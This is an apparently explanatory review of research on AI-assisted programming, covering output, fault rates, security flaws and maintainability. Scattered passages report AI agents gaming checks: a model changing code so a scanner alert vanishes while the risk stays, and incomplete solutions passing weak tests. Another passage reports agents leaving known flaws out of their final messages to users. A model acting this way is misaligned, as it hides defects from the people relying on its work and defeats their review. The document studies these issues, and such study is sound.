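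output = (½ × D⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In one stage of the model, doubling the amount of drafted work without adding human effort raises output by only 21%. Unlimited drafts would raise it by only 26%, because people cannot review and release any more than before. The full model links several such stages, so the gain shrinks further at each one.

This calculation does not include faults. If every AI draft were perfect but the team still read each one, releases would lag behind commits in the same way. Releases could also rise by 30% while each release contained more errors. The gap between 180% and 30% could therefore appear whether the software got better, got worse or stayed the same. The elasticity cannot show which of these happened, because the researchers obtained it by fitting their model to the same gap. Some of the gap could come from drafts that were not worth releasing.

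The release count also misses some finished work. Many web services deploy changes daily without publishing a numbered version, and the study does not cover software that firms build for their own use.

Data on app use from four marketplaces come slightly closer to measuring quality. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues say that the additional apps may be poor or that people may need more time to discover them, and that they cannot tell which from their data. Even if the apps are poor, newcomers may have made them, as with the new books on Amazon.

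### Failures in live use and in automated builds

None of the three studies had direct records of software failures in live use. DORA's 2025 survey comes closer because it covers urgent fixes to software already in use. It linked AI adoption to less stable delivery, and is the only large source in the group to report a deterioration.

It is unclear how much weight this finding deserves. The answers come from people describing their own teams, and teams that take more risks may also adopt AI sooner. According to He and colleagues, AI adoption was 90% in the same report, which leaves few non-users for comparison. The finding may still be consistent with the flat bug reports in Chen and Stratton's data, because a team can have more emergencies but fix them within the hour without filing a bug report, and because the firms in the two samples may differ.

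CircleCI's data, which showed build success recovering by August 2026, concern an earlier stage, when an automated system assembles the software and runs the team's tests. CircleCI sells the service that runs these builds, so it has an interest in persuading firms to spend money on testing and delivery, and its sample consists of its own customers. But the recovery doesn't obviously help it sell that service, and it suggests that some of the trouble after firms adopted AI may have been temporary. Results from data that end in March or April 2026 may therefore overstate the problems in late 2026.

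A successful build means that the code fits together and passes whatever tests the team has written. The code can still have faults that no test covers. CircleCI's success rate can rise because developers now catch more problems before merging, which would be a real improvement, or because somebody has deleted a test that kept failing, and the percentage doesn't show which happened.

### What AI developers report about their own code

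Companies that build AI models are also among their heaviest users. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports figures from a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes Claude. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

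The count is probably accurate, because a company that misstates numbers in a securities filing runs legal risks. What it means for useful output is much less clear, because it includes code that somebody later deletes or rewrites and leaves out faults, review hours and finished products. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose far more steeply than releases. Anthropic may do better than those developers, since it has early access to its own models and has reorganised its work around them, but a 45-fold increase in code is not evidence that anything else rose as much. Anthropic also has a reason to publicise the figure, because it sells Claude to programmers.

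Google DeepMind used an internal index that measures how capable its models are, rather than the amount of code written. As Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The index had risen at a steady rate. When one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited extra computing power and investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

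This measure avoids the main weakness of counting code, because nobody can raise a model's ability just by merging more changes. But a model's ability also depends on many things besides programming, such as computing power and research ideas, so a steady index does not show that the AI-written code was poor or that it saved no labour. The company's view may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

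## Is AI-assisted code more often wrong?

Company records combine the work of hundreds of people, so they rarely show whether a particular piece of AI-assisted code worked as intended. Other researchers have examined the code itself by having experienced developers review it, running scanning tools over it, or tracking it after it was merged. Their findings conflict, partly because they counted different things as faults and compared the code with different human-written code.

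### Code that passes its tests

A team usually first checks whether a change passes the project's automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. AI companies measure their models' programming ability in much the same way. One of their best-known benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its change passes the tests.

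In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on whether project maintainers would want such changes. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They either accepted each request or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

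Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection does not prove that code is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed 47 human-written changes, which the projects had merged months or years before, in with the AI-written ones. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

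The correction is rough because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore become anything from about 43% to 62% after correction. The maintainers may also have recognised some human changes from their own projects, which would make the AI changes look worse by comparison.

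Maintainers could reject a change because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean the code was wrong. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR wrote that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more basic errors among its passing changes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

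METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas developers had revised the 47 human changes after feedback before the projects first merged them. In a company, a reviewer could send an agent's first draft back, and the agent might correct it within minutes. The result therefore matters most for teams that merge whatever passes the tests. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI code.

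The figure of one half is also becoming dated, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Since June 2024, no model has remained developers' usual choice for more than about six months, according to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, commented that gaps of this size close fast when capabilities double every few months, as The Decoder reports. But test scores can improve faster than the code does. In METR's data, they rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers accepted the code, although this estimate is weak and falls to 4.1 points when it includes only models that were the best at their release. Finding out whether the gap has closed would require repeating the maintainers' review with models from 2026.

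All three projects are long established, which may also matter. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI raises productivity on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature code. If quality follows the same pattern, the problem would be smaller in new software than METR found.

### When the tests are at fault

Tests can reject correct code as well as accept faulty code. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and experienced engineers examined the suspicious tasks, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken.

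Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so working code failed them. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers reported the second problem more often than OpenAI's agents did, in 9.4% of all tasks compared with 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes are hard to interpret because the model may have done the work properly, guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or submitted an incomplete solution that the tests failed to catch.

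A company's own tests can have the same weaknesses, and a coding agent that writes both the code and the tests may also make the same mistake in both. Suppose the agent working on the online shop's discount codes wrongly assumes that customers can combine any two. It may then write a test that checks that any two codes work together, and the faulty code will pass.

### Scans of code in real projects

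Scanning tools read code without running it and flag suspicious patterns. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, used one on code that developers had kept. They searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and found 19,816. They matched the AI-written parts with human-written code of similar length and in the same language, taken from the same project before its first known use of AI.

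The AI code raised fewer alerts per 1,000 lines than the human code (10.04 versus 13.56), and the rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal. This is evidence against a general decline in quality, and the careful matching makes it more convincing than a comparison of unrelated projects.

Many of the alerts, however, have little to do with wrong results. The two most common categories, which concern unused or ineffective code, account for 51.0% of the alerts in human code and 44.6% in AI code. Without them, the human code would have about 6.6 alerts per 1,000 lines and the AI code about 5.6. The AI code would still have fewer alerts per line, but the difference would be about 16% instead of 26%.

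Developers had also chosen, edited and accepted this code before Mao and colleagues found it. The low number of alerts may therefore reflect the developers' care as much as the AI's ability. In most of the comments, developers credited general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to coding agents that change many files with little supervision.

A single rule in a scanning tool can determine whether human or AI code looks worse. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares Python code written by people with code from several AI models. The scanner flagged 429,247 defects in the human code, more than in code from OpenAI's or DeepSeek's models but fewer than in code from Qwen. But 202,259 of the human defects were violations of one rule, which discourages programmers from using parts of a program that its author has marked as internal. Without that rule,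 the human total falls to about 227,000, close to the total for OpenAI's model.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reached a much less favourable conclusion. *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI help with 150 that did not. The company counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the other group. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common. CodeRabbit gains customers if people worry about AI-written code, and it used its own scheme to classify the issues. Michels and colleagues put vendors' publications in their lowest tier of evidence for this kind of reason.

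Counting issues per pull request can also mislead, because longer pull requests have more room for faults. If the AI-assisted ones were about 1.7 times as long, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. A difference of that size is plausible. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), which sampled commits from projects that used the coding agent OpenHands, the agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for commits by people. Length probably would not explain CodeRabbit's whole result, though, because readability issues were more than three times as common in the AI group. In the study by Mao and colleagues, commits with AI code were smaller than the human ones, so no single correction for size fits every comparison.

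### Lists of typical faults

Some researchers classify the faults they find in AI code instead of counting how often they occur. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes failures in five coding tools tested in November 2025. The failures range from misunderstood business rules to repeated code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) builds a broader classification from 72 earlier studies.

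A list of faults found in AI code, sorted by kind, cannot show how often the code is wrong. Suppose researchers collect 100 faulty changes and find that 40 of them lack proper error handling. That share would be 40% whether the 100 faults came from 500 changes or from 50,000. A kind of fault can also take up a larger share of the list because other kinds have become rarer. To get a fault rate, the researchers would have to examine a random sample of all changes, including the sound ones. They would also have to apply the same checks to human-written code before saying that AI does worse.

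Lists are still useful for deciding where to look, especially when studies with different methods find the same weakness. One of DAPLab's main findings concerns error handling, the code that deals with unexpected events such as a lost connection. CodeRabbit found gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in AI-assisted pull requests as in others. In the scans by Mao and colleagues, error-handling problems made up a larger share of the alerts in AI code than in human code, although the AI code had fewer alerts overall.

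Error handling matters here because its faults are easy to miss. The discount page may work in every demonstration and fail only when the payment service stops responding halfway through an order.

### What happens after the merge

Khosravani and Mockus compared commits by three coding agents with commits by people in the same open-source projects, looking for faults in the projects' later history. They compared revert rates. They also took fixes that people had made to faulty files and checked whether an AI had written the previous commit to the same file. In the last column, 1 means that an AI had written the previous commit as often as AI's share of all commits would predict.

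| Agent | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Human fixes preceded by an AI commit, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |

Two of the three agents had fewer reverts than people, and human fixes followed all three agents' commits less often than chance would predict. Khosravani and Mockus take the last column as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects. They also checked 357 cases with a more precise method that traces the individual lines a fix changed, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time.

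The ratios probably make the agents look better than they are, however, because they count only fixes by people. A developer who notices a mistake by Claude Code may well ask Claude Code to fix it. In these projects, 55.4% of its commit messages mentioned fixing bugs, compared with 41.8% of human ones. People also tend to return to the files they work on, so a human fix may often follow a human commit even when AI code is equally faulty. The revert rates don't have this second problem, but they don't count faults that somebody patches instead of undoing.

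Mao and colleagues followed AI-written code for longer than He and colleagues, who allowed a week or two. Differences were small after 7 days. By 30 and 90 days, the AI code had received more follow-up edits than the human code and was slightly more likely to have received a fix. A minority of commits accounted for most of the extra activity. Faults that take time to surface would produce this pattern, but the comparison may exaggerate it. The researchers deliberately took the human code from periods when each project was stable, and code from such periods would be expected to receive fewer later edits, whoever wrote it.

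Even with the same code, the answer can depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) measured how long each of 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests remained unmodified. They repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices that other researchers had made. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Whether code from Devin, an agent that works more independently, outlasted human code depended on the method.

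In 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects, Rahman and colleagues found that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. The analyses treated each line as a separate piece of evidence, but lines in the same project often change together, because one decision to reorganise a program can rewrite a thousand of them. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

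Developers also change lines to add features or tidy up, so code that is soon changed was not necessarily wrong. Researchers often try to identify repairs by searching commit messages for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues found that AI classifiers agreed with human judgement much better than this kind of search did. An earlier study by Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more repairs than human code, though its lines disappeared at a similar rate. When Rahman's team applied that study's design to their own data, the result on repairs depended on how they classified the changes.

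### Outages that managers blame on AI

Surveys about failures in live use report worse results than most of the code studies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also said 35% of AI-generated code reached live use before their engineers fully understood it.

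Undo has an obvious interest in these answers, and the main figure would be hard to interpret even if every answer were accurate. The share of companies with at least one incident depends heavily on how many changes they make. Suppose one AI-assisted change in 600 causes an incident. A company that makes 1,000 such changes in six months has an 81% chance of at least one. That chance would be the same whether human-written changes failed half as often or twice as often, so it can't show whether AI-assisted code is worse. Companies will also link more incidents to AI as it writes more of their code, even if its fault rate stays the same.

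Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* covers a survey of US technology companies in which leaders rated AI code above their own staff's work at the time it was submitted. They said it was cleanly structured and had few obvious bugs. Yet production incidents had risen over the past year, and senior engineers were spending more time on repairs. AI code may have fewer visible faults but more hidden ones. Incidents could also have risen because the companies released more code.

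A company's own report on an outage could be stronger evidence than these surveys if it identified the faulty change, who or what wrote it and which checks it had passed. The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages after AI-generated commits, but a secondhand account gives few of those details. Even a complete report would explain only one failure, not show how often AI-written changes fail.

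### Why AI and human changes are hard to compare

The fault rate of AI code depends partly on which tasks developers give to AI. Mao and colleagues found that 62.2% of commits with AI code came in the 30 days before a release, compared with 69.4% of human commits. They suggest that developers avoid AI when stability matters most. If so, AI's fault rate may be low partly because it gets safer tasks. Its fault rate can also be higher because of the tasks it gets, as when a team gives agents the tedious repairs in its oldest and most fragile code.

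The kind of work a researcher sees also depends on whether they study pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that 45% of Devin's classified pull requests added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among the commits Devin made directly, 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs. A study of pull requests and a study of commits could therefore produce different results for Devin even if its work were equally reliable in both.

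Much AI-written code carries no label. When Khosravani and Mockus searched for Claude Code's commits by its official account alone, they found only 3.3% of the commits that their combined methods identified. Studies that compare AI and human code can count such missed commits as human, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose AI changes have 12 faults per 100 and human changes have 8, so AI's rate is 50% higher. If a third of the "human" changes are really AI-written, that group will have about 9.3 faults per 100, and AI's rate will seem only 29% higher. Labelled code may also differ from other AI-written code. Somebody who writes "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may be especially careful, or may be warning colleagues that they do not fully understand it.

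Finally, people may inspect AI code more strictly than human code. Suppose AI and human changes each contain 10 faults per 100 changes, but reviewers catch 8 of the faults in AI changes and only 5 in human ones. A study of review comments would find 60% more faults in the AI code. A study of faults found after the merge would find 60% fewer, because reviewers missed only 2 instead of 5. METR reduced this problem by hiding who wrote each change, and a scanning tool applies the same rules to all code. Researchers studying ordinary company work would need to add up the faults found before and after the merge.

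## Is AI-assisted code less secure?

AI models still often write insecure code when a task gives them the opportunity. Whether they do so more often than people is much less certain, because most studies don't compare their code with similar code written by people. One of the few that did found that code developers had largely left to an agent had nearly four times as many new security alerts per line as human-written code. Code that people and agents wrote together had only slightly more.

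### A flaw that ordinary tests miss

Suppose the online shop has a page that shows a customer's past orders. Before sending the page for order 1001, the program should check that the visitor has logged in and that the order belongs to that visitor. If the programmer forgets the second check, every honest customer still sees the right page. But anyone who logs in and changes 1001 to 1002 in the page's URL can read a stranger's name, address and purchases.

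The shop's tests would probably pass, because developers mostly test what customers should be able to do. To find this flaw, someone has to test that one customer can't retrieve another's order. The change also counts as one merged pull request whether or not it includes the check, which may be only a line or two long.

A security failure can occur without a faulty line of code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by leaving a debugging file in the package that users download. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) attributes the leak to a packaging mistake that unit testing could not have caught. Xie treats it as a failure of AI-written software because Anthropic's developers had used Claude Code to write most of the tool. But this does not show that AI wrote the packaging rule, or that a person would have remembered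 to exclude the file.

### The first experiments

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks in which security mattered. Xie reports that Copilot produced vulnerable code in about 40% of them. The researchers picked these tasks for their risk, so the share in everyday code would be lower. The figure also doesn't show how often programmers would have made the same mistakes.

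The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that their code was secure. This experiment bears more directly on AI-assisted work because the participants could correct what the assistant wrote. Both experiments tested tools that are now several generations old, so neither can show how secure AI-assisted code is today.

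### Tests of what models write

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution. The models wrote the insecure one 45% of the time, a widely quoted figure that Security Today reported in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's July 2026 update, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer*, put the failure rate at 44%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed 32% of the time. By late October, Claude and GPT-6 topped the rankings, but *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described progress as slow.

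Like CodeRabbit, Veracode has a commercial interest in such results, and its July announcement recommends several of its own products. It also tested the models alone, without instructions to write secure code or the tools and reviewers that coding agents usually work with, so the results describe first drafts.

The average also hides very large differences between kinds of flaw, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) sets out.

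| Kind of flaw | What can go wrong | Secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | An attacker can break the encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | The database runs a visitor's text as a command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | One visitor's text runs as a program in another's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A visitor forges entries in the program's log | 12% |

With equal numbers of tasks for these four flaws, the average would be 49%. If four-fifths of the tasks concerned the first two flaws, the same models would average about 71%. The overall figure depends on which tasks Veracode chose, so it doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is vulnerable, although The AI Downside presents it that way.

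Veracode's conclusion that security has stalled deserves some caution too, because the 56% average success rate covers all the models it has tracked since the programme began and would rise slowly even if new models were much better. But six of the 11 models in the July ranking scored only 50% to 53%, which suggests that most of them had not improved much.

Kahn and Hastings (2026) also concluded in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* that the choice of model makes little difference. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to each write three scripts that an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails and one to sort files. Claude Code then reviewed each script for security problems.

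Kahn and Hastings's comparison cannot rank the models, because they told Claude Code to list no more than five problems per script. It listed five for each of the nine scripts, or 15 per model. A script with 50 flaws would have scored the same as one with five. After merging duplicates, they counted 12 to 14 different problems per model, but the limit left little room for a larger difference. Some of the problems, such as unused code, would also be of little use to an attacker.

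Nine of the 17 kinds of problem appeared in code from all three models. For example, scripts for each of the three tasks could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. If several models tend to make the same mistakes, a company can't rely on a second model to avoid them, though the second model might still find them if asked to look.

### AI-written code in real projects

Vulnerable code is less common in real projects than in tests designed to tempt a model into insecure solutions, because developers usually choose and edit AI-written code before they keep it, and most of their tasks are not designed that way. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that carried a label crediting an AI tool. About 12% contained at least one recognised kind of security weakness, and results were worst for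 Python files. The scan did not compare these files with human-written ones of the same length and purpose, so it does not show whether AI made the projects less secure. Mao and colleagues did match AI code with human code, and found that high-risk alerts of all kinds were about equally common in both.

*SWE-chat* (2026) compares commits by how the developer worked with the agent. The researchers ran a security scanner on each project before and after every commit and counted the new alerts. In vibe coding, the developer describes what the program should do and accepts the agent's code with little review.

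| How developers made the commit | New security alerts per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.12 |
| Person and agent together | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 |

The small difference between the first two rows suggests that much of the risk comes from working without supervision. However, developers may also vibe-code different things, such as new websites, where scanners raise more alerts than they do for a mathematical library. An alert also indicates only a possible flaw. To separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the project, researchers would need to give the same tasks to developers who work in each of the three ways.

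### How agents copy existing flaws

A coding agent reads the surrounding project before it writes, so that its code fits in. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also copy the security flaws they find there. The study gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

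In the first experiment, agents built web applications in a folder that already held up to five finished ones. None of the 96 tasks required the existing applications. Sun and colleagues then ran automated attacks on the new applications, for example by trying to read files that should have been inaccessible. Compared with an empty folder, a folder of insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that both worked and withstood the attacks by an average of 3.4 percentage points. A folder of secure applications raised it by 4.4 points.

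The second experiment used five real projects written in C or C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not. At 20 places where the projects had once had such a flaw, the researchers removed the code and asked an agent to write it again. They then ran an input that had triggered the original flaw. All five agents did worse when similar code nearby was insecure, by 35.4 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that passed this test 91% of the time when the nearby code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure.

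Good examples probably explain part of this large difference. In some cases the surrounding secure code contained almost the same safety check that the agent needed to write. The second experiment had no neutral version of the project, so it cannot separate that help from the harm done by bad examples. The first experiment could separate them, and the harm there was much smaller. Human programmers might copy bad examples just as readily, since people had presumably written most of the original flaws at these 20 places, but Sun and colleagues did not test any human programmers.

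Instructions changed the size of the effect in the C and C++ projects but did not remove it.

| Instruction to the agent | Difference between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid copying bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Many teams ask agents to follow the project's existing style, usually to make the code easier to maintain. In an old project with insecure coding practices, this instruction can make new code less secure. In the web experiment, the warning about bugs also made agents benefit less from secure examples, so they seem to have relied less on existing code whether or not it was secure.

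The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. But their final messages to the user rarely mentioned it, so a developer who read only those messages would usually have no reason to look further. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

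Asking for a separate review therefore looks like an easy precaution. The researchers did not report how often the agents would raise false alarms about secure code, and that rate would determine how much work these reviews create.

Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw will become an example for the next change, making the project steadily less secure. Their experiments cover only one step of that cycle. Flaws unrelated to the new task had little consistent effect. Both this and any repairs would slow the spread.

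### Why a count of vulnerabilities is not a rate

Security flaws reported in widely used software often get a public catalogue number called a CVE. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for catalogued flaws that AI tools introduced. It listed 74 by 20 March 2026 and 78 by 24 March. The monthly number rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

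To find them, the researchers start with the commit that repaired a flaw and trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. They then search that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. Finally, an AI model judges whether the earlier commit caused the flaw. Vibe Security Radar explains that this method works only if the repair is public and the AI tool left a trace.

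The true number is almost certainly higher. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that it was probably five to ten times what they could detect. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that seemed to be heavily vibe-coded. It had more than 300 security advisories (public notices of a flaw), but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most traces of AI.

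Even a complete count of flaws would not show how risky AI-written code is without the number of AI-written commits. Suppose developers merged 10,000 such commits in January and 60,000 in March. With six flaws in January and 35 in March, the rate would be about 0.06% in both months, and AI-written code would be no less secure than before. If the number of commits had only doubled, the rate would have nearly tripled. Calculating the rate also requires knowing when each flaw entered the code.

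The small number of cases doesn't show that AI code is safe, either. The 78 cases are about one in 600 of the 46,831 advisories the project scanned, but only 24% of those advisories had a known repair that the researchers could trace. Among those, the 78 cases are about one in 144. If labelled AI code made up less than one line in 144 of the code that people were examining for flaws, it would still have more than its share of them. Nobody has published how much of that code was labelled AI code.

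The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. A popular project attracts more security researchers than an obscure one, and AI tools now make the search easier. More known flaws can mean the software is getting safer, provided that someone fixes them.

### Proofs that software cannot crash

AI can also help to formally verify some software, which used to be too expensive for most projects. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program behaves properly on every input of a certain kind, not just the inputs a test tries, and a computer checks each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are reusable pieces of software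 that other programs build on.

The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude still found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to send inputs to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They guarantee that these programs will finish without a crash or a memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. It does not cover library code that the test programs never reach.

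For the flaws it covers, this is stronger evidence of security than any scan or review. It would have ruled out many of the memory errors in Sun's second experiment. But it would not have revealed the missing permission check in the online shop, because a page that shows one customer another's order does not crash. To prove the page is secure, someone would first have to write down exactly who may see which orders, and a mistake in that rule would carry over into the proof.

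### Do repairs keep pace with new flaws?

The number of known flaws has grown much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 10,492 GitHub-reviewed security advisories between January and 23 September 2026, compared with about 3,400 to 3,700 in each of the three previous years. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about four times that of a usual year. OpenClaw, the largest single contributor, accounted for only 6% of the advisories.

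This growth could come from more flaws in new code, a better search for old ones, or both. Many advisories cite the commit that repaired the flaw, so the increase partly reflects repairs. AI is doing some of these repairs. From July to September, 6.4% to 9.9% of each month's advisories cited a commit with visible signs of AI involvement, up from about 1% or less before December 2025. The real share is probably higher, because those signs often disappear when developers combine several commits into one. Segal and colleagues did not check whether the repairs were sound, and some of the cited commits may only have been related to a repair.

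Until about April, GitHub's reviewers checked most advisories almost as soon as projects disclosed them, but from May they fell further and further behind. GitHub uses reviewed advisories to warn developers whose software depends on a vulnerable library, so a delay can leave those developers exposed even when a fix already exists. The wait for review was not clearly longer or shorter for advisories that cited AI-assisted commits than for others from the same months.

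AI-written repairs can introduce new problems. Surikov had four Claude models write short Python programs for 26 tasks with known security risks, then repair them with the help of a second AI reviewer. The repairs reduced the number of scanner alerts by 42% on average, or by 57% when the models were also given the scanner's first results. But 15% to 22% of repairs added at least one new kind of alert. The 57% may also somewhat overstate the improvement in security, since a model that has the scanner's results can sometimes change the code so that the alert disappears but the risk remains.

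Agents' security work in real projects is similarly mixed. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 scanner alerts across 675 such pull requests. The most common alert was for inefficient text searches that an attacker could use to overload a program. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a case in which code from GitHub Copilot left a project open to attack, and a developer later fixed the flaw with Copilot's help.

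In *SWE-chat*, commits introduced more alerts than they fixed in all three ways of working, including when people worked without AI. Unrepaired flaws were therefore already building up, and faster output can add to them even if the code gets only slightly worse. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a month at the human rate of 0.12 flaws per 1,000 lines, and repairs a tenth of its existing flaws each month. It adds 12 flaws a month, and the total levels off at about 120. If the team doubles its output by working with agents, at 0.15 flaws per 1,000 lines, it adds 30 flaws a month and the total rises towards 300. To keep the total at 120, the team would have to repair a quarter of its flaws each month.

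## Does AI-assisted code become harder to maintain?

Code that works correctly and is secure can still take longer to change each year. Studies of open-source projects report that code grows more complex after developers adopt AI tools, although in the most detailed study this result depends on the statistical method. A controlled experiment timed developers who later worked on the code, and found no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it.

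### Maintenance cost and its proxies

Code is harder to maintain when later changes to it take more labour. The most direct way to measure this is to time people as they change code they have never seen. Such tests are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compute proxies that they can apply to thousands of projects.

| Measure | What it records | How it relates to maintenance cost |
|---|---|---|
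| Later developer's time | Hours someone needs to change another person's code | Direct, but only for the changes timed |
| Complexity | How many conditions and branches a reader must follow | Proxy: such code tends to be harder to understand |
| Duplication | The share of lines that repeat elsewhere | Proxy: one change may need making in several places |
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a tool finds without running the program | Proxy: includes false alarms and matters of style |
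| Code churn | The share of new code that someone soon rewrites or deletes | Proxy: includes planned changes as well as repairs |

The scanning tool SonarQube computes a score called cognitive complexity. The score goes up with each condition in the code, and goes up more when one condition sits inside another, so a long list of simple steps scores low. If the online shop's program checks whether a customer is a member, then within that check whether the order is large enough, and within that whether a sale is on, each check adds more to the score than the one before it.

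Researchers often add up complexity and warnings over a whole project. These totals rise as the project grows, even if the new code is as clear as the old. A bigger program takes more work to maintain, but its extra features may justify that work. The term "technical debt" is narrower and covers shortcuts but not growth itself.

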